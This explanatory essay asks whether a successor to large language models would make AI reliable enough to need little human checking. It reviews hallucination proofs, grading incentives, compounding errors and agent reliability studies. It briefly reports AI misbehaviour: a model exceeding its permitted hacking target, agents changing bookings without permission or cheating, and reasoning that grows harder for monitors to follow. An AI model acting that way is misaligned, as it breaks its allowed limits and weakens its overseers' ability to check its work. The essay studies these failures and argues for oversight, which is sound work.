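# Could a Breakthrough Replace Large Language Models as the Basis of Reliable AI, and Can Experts Predict It?

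## The claim that something better will replace language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. LLMs write software, prove theorems and do office work. They also make mistakes that a careful person would not, such as citing papers that do not exist, changing their answer when someone rewords the question, or deleting data they were told to leave alone. A plausible false statement that a model presents as true is usually called a "hallucination".

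Many people expect these mistakes to end when a new kind of AI replaces LLMs. They think the mistakes come from the nature of LLMs, and that the new kind will be reliable enough to need little checking. Whether they are right matters to a hospital or bank that must decide this year how many people to pay for checking.

### How developers build and use a language model

Most leading models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A neural network consists of simple, connected processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes errors. The transformer's distinguishing feature is attention, a mechanism that gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

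The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues, describes how developers turn a transformer into a product. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but has not been trained to respond to people. In post-training, developers show it examples of good work in some field, or reward the outputs that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass a program's checks. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

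Since 2024 the leading developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes how reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches a model to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. The extra steps use more computing power each time someone asks a question.

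People rarely use a language model on its own. Developers surround it with ordinary software that gives it a memory, a web browser or somewhere to run code. An LLM that plans, acts through these tools, looks at the result and plans again is called an agent. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the same model, Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, install and test software, and keep notes during jobs too long for it to process at once. It scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These scores are averages, so they leave out much of what a person relying on the system needs to know.

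### What reliability means

Reliability covers how often a system fails at its task, how consistent it is across runs, how well it copes with changed conditions, and whether it signals when it may be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy.

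Their formula for consistency shows why accuracy is not enough. Each task is run several times, *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks. Two agents can both have an accuracy of 50% but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, *p* is either 1 or 0 for each task and its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, *p* is 0.5 throughout and its consistency is 0. An employer can give the first agent only the tasks it does well, but has to check every task the second one does.

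Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by comparing an agent's accuracy under normal conditions with its accuracy when a tool times out, a database changes its date format, or a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability depends partly on calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm follows. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% could still have a good average score. When they tested 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

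Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people check, correct, refuse or stop what an AI system does. It takes work, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, found when they let LLMs draft most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so each of the four authors separately checked every reference. They still missed a different kind of error. The published text says the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds a post at Meta, although he had told the company months earlier that he was leaving.

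### The optimistic argument

The strongest case for expecting a replacement begins with an earlier change in AI's foundations. Researchers once wrote rules by hand, then networks that learned from examples did what those rules could not, and few people now spend their careers repairing the old rule systems. LLMs learn to produce probable text, which is sometimes false, so at least some of their errors look built in. Well-funded researchers are working on designs that predict events in the world or check each step by logic. Present models already help with AI research, which should shorten the wait. On this view, building a large, permanent system of human checking around today's models would mean spending heavily on faults that are about to disappear.

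The argument has four premises:

1. The errors are specific to LLMs.
2. Another design removes them.
3. That design arrives soon enough to matter.
4. Therefore heavy human oversight is a temporary need.

Despite the "therefore," the last claim does not follow from the others alone. It also assumes that people supervise AI only because it makes the kind of mistake LLMs make.

Any of these four claims could be false even if the others are true. If hallucination comes from having to answer without enough information, a new design will hallucinate too, however soon it arrives. If the errors do come from predicting text, a design that avoids them might be good at predicting how objects move but useless on a question of tax law. It might also fail in new ways that nobody has yet catalogued. A design could do everything its inventors hope but not arrive until 2055, leaving organisations to live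 with the errors of LLMs for three decades. And people may want to supervise even a very dependable system. Rabanser and colleagues note that American regulators hold aviation to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Airliners still carry two pilots. Someone also has to answer for a refused loan or a missed diagnosis, and Belle argues in *Beyond Large Language Models* that questions of accountability "cannot rest on technological solutions alone".

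The argument requires all four of its steps to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each step is 80% likely given the steps before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The conclusion could still come true without a replacement for LLMs, since LLMs themselves might become dependable enough. OpenAI reports a test in which models faced difficult or impossible hacking tasks. Its previous model, running without the usual safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The test covers only one narrow kind of failure, but if LLMs improved in the same way on other kinds, they could need less oversight.

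### What counts as a breakthrough

People who predict a breakthrough may mean a replacement for LLMs, a component added to them, or a better way to train them.

LeCun, who helped invent the networks that let computers recognise images, wants to replace LLMs. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to found AMI, for which he raised a reported $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) summarises his view that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. AMI is building world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to an action. LeCun's own proposal for learning such predictions is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). No replacement has yet happened at the top of the commercial field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still describes the company's most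 capable model as a large language model.

Belle is thinking of a component added to the LLM. An LLM that can run code can calculate and check an arithmetic answer instead of guessing it. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a neural network to guide the search for a proof and a symbolic engine to enforce the logic. Belle concedes that competition mathematics suits this approach unusually well because its rules are fixed and its solutions can be checked, and that less formal problems are harder.

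Training can improve without changing the network's design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to using more computing power when the model runs, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

Whether the improvement comes from a replacement, an added component or better training matters to anyone who checks AI output. A replacement would make much of what people have learned about LLM failures obsolete, and it would have no track record of its own. An added component helps only where it has something to check. Better training reaches users as the next version of a product they already have, and they may not notice that a lot has changed.

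The boundaries are blurred, though, as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 shows. OpenAI's o1, released that September, was still an LLM that produced its output one piece at a time, but reinforcement learning had taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. If a paradigm is the basic way developers build and train a family of AI systems, then the building had hardly changed, but the training had changed a good deal. The effects were large, and in 2025 reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Someone who said in 2023 that LLMs could never do this without a new idea can claim to have been right, and so can someone who said that LLMs would do it.

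The network itself changed in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of it uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Raschka, who writes about model design, thinks people have exaggerated the importance of this change, since looping only means passing data through the same layers again. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers without storing more weights. The safety experts in Kahn's article still worry that looping will hasten the point at which people can no longer follow an agent's reasoning. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which it attributes to the model's greater control over what it writes and its need for fewer written steps. If the experts are right about looping, even a change too small to count as a new paradigm can make oversight harder, so a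 new design would not necessarily need less supervision.

### Who expects what

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, and forecasts of when it will arrive vary with the definition. One group, the "scaling maximalists", thinks present designs are enough, given more computing power and incremental improvements. Another, the "paradigm shift advocates", thinks deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, needs something more than scale, but its members differ widely on how much more.

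| Position | What AGI requires | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Present designs at greater scale, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Further scaling and targeted changes of design | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | A new paradigm, because deep learning meets fundamental limits | 2050s or later |

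RAND's third group, the "economic skeptics", doubt that the economy will change quickly even if the technology does, and they can hold any view about LLMs. All the groups are ideal types. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is RAND's example of a scaling maximalist. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce the next generation of models. LeCun is harder to place, and Sarma and colleagues cite the same 2022 paper of his to describe both ends of the paradigm shift camp. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

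Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, is at the sceptical end because he doubts both present designs and how far deep learning can go. Like the optimists, he believes something must supersede LLMs, but he does not share their confidence about when. An article that quotes him, or LeCun, as saying that LLMs have hit a wall therefore supports the claim that present designs fall short, but not the claim that a better one is close. If deep learning as a whole is limited, the wait should be longer. The same caution applies to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

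According to Sarma and colleagues, some advocates of a paradigm shift think LLMs may be unable to invent the designs that would succeed them. If so, AI would do little to speed up the search for its own replacement, contrary to what optimists hope.

Sarma and colleagues also name evidence that could help settle the dispute, especially whether larger models can handle tasks that are new to them. Since they wrote, Astra has scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must navigate unfamiliar environments. It needed no more actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. I would count this as evidence for the scaling side, but Astra's network is partly looped, so advocates of targeted design changes can cite it too.

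### AGI and reliability

RAND's dates are for AGI, and most of the quotable statements about the future of LLMs are also about AGI. AGI concerns what a system can do, which is different from reliability, or how dependably the system does it.

LeCun's examples are mostly about capability rather than reliability. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He granted that LLMs do well in coding and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account based on The Korea Herald. Even if these points are true, a hospital could not use them to estimate how often an LLM will misstate a dose. He came closer to addressing reliability when he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture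 and safety engineering could keep the risks under control, as 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports. That solution relies on engineering around the model as well as on a new design.

Whether a system is AGI and whether it is reliable are separate questions, as the release of Astra showed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its alignment tests, which examine whether the model stays within the limits people set for it, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". These statements don't contradict each other, because people have general intelligence and still make mistakes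 every day, while an autopilot seldom fails at its job without having any. A bank therefore can't use a forecast of AGI for 2035, or a prediction that LLMs will never reach AGI, to judge when it could stop checking its system's work.

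## Where the errors come from and which would survive a change of design

Some of the errors are specific to LLMs, and a different design could remove them. Others come from missing information, the way developers grade their models, or the difficulty of the task, and a successor would have them too. The optimistic argument assumes that all the errors are specific to LLMs.

### How true training data can lead to false statements

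In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked whether a base model would still produce falsehoods if everything in its training data were true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells LLMs, but their central result is a proof that others can check.

They compare writing with a job that looks easier, which is telling valid statements from errors. They call it the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Half the items in the test are valid statements from the training data, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random, such as wrong birthdays. A language model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. A model that does badly on the test must also write errors, at a rate of at least

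err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a text the base model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold in the test is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) compares the model's own writing with the training data. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. They make up some share of what the model writes and some share of the training data, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

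Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the model labels them all errors. It mislabels only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model names a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

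The factor of 2 comes from looking at the texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the model's error rate on the test, because the errors share half of the test equally. The model writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. Below the threshold, the model's mistakes on the test are valid texts to which it gave too low a probability. The model writes texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training data, to within δ. Valid texts account for little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, because the model gives each one a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors.

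The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pre-training makes it small. If texts to which the model assigns high probability made up 70% of its output but 60% of the training data, then scaling down their probabilities would improve the model's training score. Training continues until no such easy improvement is left. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose base model had well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions and lost some of that calibration in post-training.

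A real model's training data contains some birthdays many times, some once and some not at all. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much is missing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

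The exact version subtracts 2/364 to account for the number of wrong dates, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for chance variation in the training sample, and δ. With a billion training examples (*N*), the first two corrections are about half a percentage point each, so the bound is about 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method that errs at almost exactly this rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much. The bound's predictions fit what people see. For example, models seldom get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training data.

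### What a successor would inherit

The proof covers any system that developers fit to a body of data so that its output follows the same distribution, whether or not the system is a transformer or predicts the next word. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already reached this conclusion for a simpler case without questions or the option of declining to answer. The bound would also apply to a successor fitted to data in the same way.

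No design can recover an arbitrary fact that it has no evidence about, and one step in the proof shows why. If a birthday is missing from the training data, we can imagine choosing the true date after training has finished. The model would be the same whichever date we chose, because its training didn't depend on it. The same reasoning applies to a world model, a logic engine or a person, so designs can differ only in what they do when they lack the evidence.

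Kalai and colleagues note that a database of questions and answers plus a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The bound covers this case through δ. If a model answers "I don't know" to every question while the training data always gives the date, δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. So a model that makes no errors has to be miscalibrated as measured by δ, and post-training can make it so. A model that declines whenever it is unsure no longer writes like its training data, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy, which is the calibration users care about.

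The system can also look up the missing fact, as LLMs already do with search engines and databases. When the search finds nothing, the system must again either guess or admit that it doesn't know.

For these reasons Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, says that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A hospital could therefore have a system that never invents a dose but still leaves staff to find many doses themselves.

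Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not help by itself. In their framework, a model that produces any statement outside its training data will almost certainly produce some false ones. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, because false statements far outnumber true ones, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones. They say such results could also apply to architectures not yet discovered.

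Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen. Das and Srivastava tested a looser case with very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. They leave open whether this holds for modern LLMs and suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination even while the model keeps producing new statements.

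### Wide-ranging output and the need for wrong examples

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) observe in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a system that only printed "I am a language model" would never hallucinate. But people want a system that can produce every valid answer and no invalid ones. Whether any learner can do both is a question in the theory of language learning, where a "language" is a set of valid strings.

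In a toy language whose strings are whole numbers, the rule may be that every whole number is valid, or that only numbers from −10 up are valid, or from −11 up, and so on without end. A learner sees valid numbers one at a time. It can avoid errors by naming only new positive numbers, which are valid under every rule. But if every whole number is valid, covering the full range means eventually naming −5,000. If the lowest number seen so far is −40, the learner cannot tell whether −5,000 is valid, because the examples fit both "every whole number" and "from −40 up". However many examples it sees, it will have the same problem with numbers below the lowest one.

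Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, some algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings. Their algorithm does this by narrowing the range of strings it produces, and they asked whether another algorithm could avoid the narrowing. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most interesting collections of languages, none can. A generator that made no errors and could produce every valid string would make it possible to identify the true language, and earlier theorists had shown that no learner can do that for these collections from valid examples alone.

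The result covers every system that produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, even if it can call a code interpreter or another AI model. It holds for any finite amount of computing per token. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds that systems can succeed on more collections with each increase in the permitted rate of hallucination, but that some collections remain impossible whatever the rate.

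Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. In the toy language, once the learner is told that −41 is wrong, it can safely name everything from −40 up. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner given such negative examples can combine full range with correct output for any countable collection of languages. Developers already supply a version of these examples in post-training, when people or programs mark a model's answers as wrong. The theorems describe what happens as examples increase without limit, so they give no error rate for a real product. They do suggest that a successor trained only on valid examples would need correction as much as an LLM does.

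### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess, even if post-training can teach them to admit ignorance, because the tests reward guessing. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of 0.05 points, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. Developers use these scores to choose data, designs and finished models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

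Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in Nature, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins. If each wrong answer cost a point, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

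The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *c*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A quiz app might use the 50% threshold and a hospital the 90% one.

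Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would change what developers prefer by trying a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. The safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so it looked harmful under ordinary marking. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised all four scores. Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's average score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22.

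None of this needs a new paradigm, and a new paradigm would not bring it about, because the same leaderboards would still reward a successor for guessing. But changing the scoring is not enough to solve the problem either. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models were overconfident even though they had been told the penalties. The experiment changed only the instructions and the scoring, so it leaves open how much better models would become if developers trained them under such rules from the start.

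### Do small errors add up?

LeCun objects more directly to the design, arguing that errors compound because an LLM writes one token after another, each depending on those before it. If the chance of a fatal mistake at each step is ε, and no mistake can be undone, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is right is (1 − ε)^*n*. A system that is 99% reliable per step has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000.

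The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. If a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of them, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. At 1,000 steps, the chance is back to 37%. A check of that quality therefore lets a system do jobs ten times as long at the same risk, but no longer. The check has to find mistakes that the system missed, so a second look by the same model may catch far fewer than 90%.

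The formula also treats every step as essential. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" of openly available reasoning models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. If a model can drop half its steps and do nearly as well, a mistake in one of them need not ruin the answer. The number of tokens is therefore a poor choice for *n*. A better choice would be the number of decisions the result depends on, which is usually smaller and hard to count.

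Success on long tasks is evidence against the strong form of the argument. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. According to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the model had no software to check its steps. If errors had simply accumulated at a constant rate, a long correct proof should have been almost impossible.

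The surviving part of LeCun's argument applies well beyond LLMs. A clerk who makes one uncorrected mistake per 100 boxes will also get most long forms wrong. A world model that predicts 100 moments ahead, feeding each prediction into the next, can drift in the same way. A new design could still help by making fewer mistakes per step or by revising a whole plan before acting on any of it, but its developers would have to show that it does.

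### Does fixed computing per token set a limit?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, estimate that a transformer performs about *N*²·*d* operations on an input of *N* tokens, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, regardless of the input's content. When they gave a small Llama model 17-token prompts, it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle. Some tasks need more operations than the model performs. The Sikkas conclude that an LLM given such a task will "unavoidably hallucinate", and that an agent built on an LLM will too.

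Their examples include multiplying large matrices and listing every string of a given length. They rely on a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that more computing time allows a machine to solve problems it could not solve with less. The theorem is correct, and it is also true that nobody can finish a task in fewer steps than it requires.

The weak point in the argument is the step from one token to a whole answer, because an LLM does a fixed amount of work per token but can produce many tokens. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working, it runs its network 10,000 times, and each run can use the results of the earlier ones. A computer's processor also does a fixed amount of work per cycle, yet it can run very long programs. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of meaningless dots could take the place of written reasoning.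 This suggests that part of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation, whatever the words are.

Sikka and Sikka anticipated this reply and gave two reasons to doubt it. The first is that each step still has the same limit, so a single step could be too hard. That is true of some ways of dividing a task, but people and programs routinely break big calculations into steps small enough to do. The second reason, which does identify a real constraint, is that models can use far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks require. For example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* discs, so 20 discs take over a million. The Sikkas cite work by Apple researchers in which the performance of reasoning models collapsed on harder versions of the puzzle. Bubeck, who works for the company that makes GPT-5.5, told Quanta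 Magazine that the result came from a training quirk and that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. He also suggested that someone repeat the tests.

For exact calculation, the best way to overcome the limit on computing per token is to use a tool. An LLM can write a ten-line program to multiply two matrices and run it on an ordinary processor, where that limit does not apply. The Sikkas accept that several LLMs working together can do more than one, and mention composite systems as a way around the limits. But their theorem also covers "an LLM-based agent", and current agents usually have tools.

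The word "hallucinate" is also too strong. A limit on computing explains why a system cannot find an answer, but does not force it to answer as if it had found one. The Sikkas use the word much more broadly than usual, counting even an accidentally correct response as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly.

### Can one agent check another?

The Sikkas claim that an LLM-based agent in general cannot verify another agent's solution to a task beyond its computing limit, because verification is often harder than the task itself. If they are right, agents working on hard tasks could not reach the 90% repair rate in the reply to LeCun.

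Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The agent must check someone's claim to have the shortest route. For 20 cities there are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 61 quadrillion. The Sikkas say the agent would need to compare the claimed route with all of them if it uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations.

The argument depends mostly on that condition. Even an exact solution doesn't require trying every route. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 is guaranteed to find the shortest route in roughly *n*²·2^*n* steps, about 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. An agent can check whether a claimed route is the shortest by running such a program and comparing the two lengths. Checking a claim like this is therefore never much harder than solving the problem.

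Many answers are far easier to check than to find. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can be very hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication and a quick test that each number is prime. Proof-checking software can confirm each step of a proof that took great ingenuity to find. So the verification claim holds for a single LLM that must judge an answer with little working and no tools, but not for agents in general.

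Some checks still require too much computation. The number of steps in the Held–Karp method more than doubles with each added city, and although better methods can solve much larger cases, no known method is fast on every large case. The Sikkas also mention the verification of software and hardware, where the number of states to examine can grow exponentially with the number of components. These limits apply to every kind of computer, so they give no reason to expect a successor to LLMs to do better. Other tasks have no exact test. For example, no program can check exactly whether a legal memo's treatment of the precedents is sensible. For that kind of work, an employer cannot tell by counting operations whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

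### Errors that a better design can remove

Some errors depend on a model's design. In the 1980s and 1990s, the dominant language models were trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the pronoun is too far back for a trigram model to use. If the two sentences are equally common, the model must get the ending wrong at least half the time. Transformers can use words from much further back, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

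Letter counting is a more recent case. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. LLMs receive words in chunks, in this case something like D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the individual letters. A network that read single letters might avoid the problem, but better training was enough to fix it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got the right answer by spelling out the word first.

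Invented references may be the optimists' best example of an error that a change of design could remove. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so the bound for one-off facts does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on systematic facts such as sums, and they conclude that different architectures and learning methods may reduce such errors. A design that stored titles and authors as reliably as a database could have spared RAND's authors much of their checking, but so could an LLM that looked up each reference before printing it.

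Kalai and colleagues also list causes of error that have more to do with the data or the question than with the network. A model may repeat falsehoods from its training data. It may wrongly answer a question unlike those it has seen, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Or it may answer about mobile phones when the user meant landlines, because the question didn't specify which.

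The first premise is therefore true of only some errors. A new design could help most where the information is available but the model stores or processes it badly. It could do little where the information is missing, and in several of the remaining cases developers can already fix the error without replacing the LLM.

| Type of error | Main cause | Could a new design remove it? | What already helps |
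|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a one-off fact | Too little evidence in the training data | No, it could only decline or look the fact up | Search, declining to answer |
| Confident guess | Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" | No, if developers keep the same tests | Penalties for errors |
| Invalid output from a wide-ranging system | Training on valid examples alone | No, if it learns from the same examples | Feedback on wrong output |
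| Invented reference to a well-known work | Poor storage of repeated facts | Yes | Databases, search |
| Miscounted letters, wrong sums | Poor representation of the task | Yes | Written reasoning, calculators, code |
| Mistakes that build up over a long task | Unrepaired errors at each step | Partly, with fewer errors per step or better planning | Checks and repairs along the way |
| Failure on an unfamiliar kind of question | Difference between training and use | Partly, if it generalises better | Broader training, tests on new cases |
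| Repeated falsehood | False statements in the training data | No, if it learns from the same data | Better data, post-training |
| Answer to the wrong question | Missing context | No, though it could ask | Clarifying questions |
| Failure on an intractable calculation | Difficulty of the problem for any computer | No | Approximations, declining to answer |

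## How reliable present systems are

A replacement for LLMs will have to be more reliable than the LLMs available when it arrives. Today's models can finish much longer jobs than models from two years ago could, and they break fewer rules and estimate their own accuracy better. They still often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and some cheat far more than others.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

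Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, changing bookings or issuing refunds for simulated passengers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

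Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The tests also included five rewordings of the instructions, tools that had a 20% chance of failing, and changes to date formats and field names. The models rated their own confidence after finishing, and another LLM checked for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The airline requests in τ-bench are more structured than GAIA's tasks, which may make steady behaviour easier, but the two tests differ in other ways.

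Consistency stayed low in every model. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A developer who shows only the best of five attempts can therefore make an erratic agent look almost perfect. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and their costs varied widely. The researchers had switched off the random element in the models' choice of words where they could. It is often on in ordinary use, so agents could be even less consistent there.

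Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, even though they did better on calibration, robustness and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that the formula counts a task as perfectly consistent if an agent fails it every time, so a weak model can score well by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The result is therefore a poor reason to choose a smaller model.

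Tool failures and format changes did little harm to most models. Rewording the request did more harm, which is odd because a person would usually find a broken tool harder to deal with than different wording.

The results on predictability were mixed. Calibration clearly improved, and the Claude models did especially well. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

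Discrimination matters because it helps users decide which answers to check. Suppose two agents each get 70% of tasks right. One always reports 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The study's measure of predictability is the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) across all tasks. The first agent scores 0.79 and the second scores 0.97.

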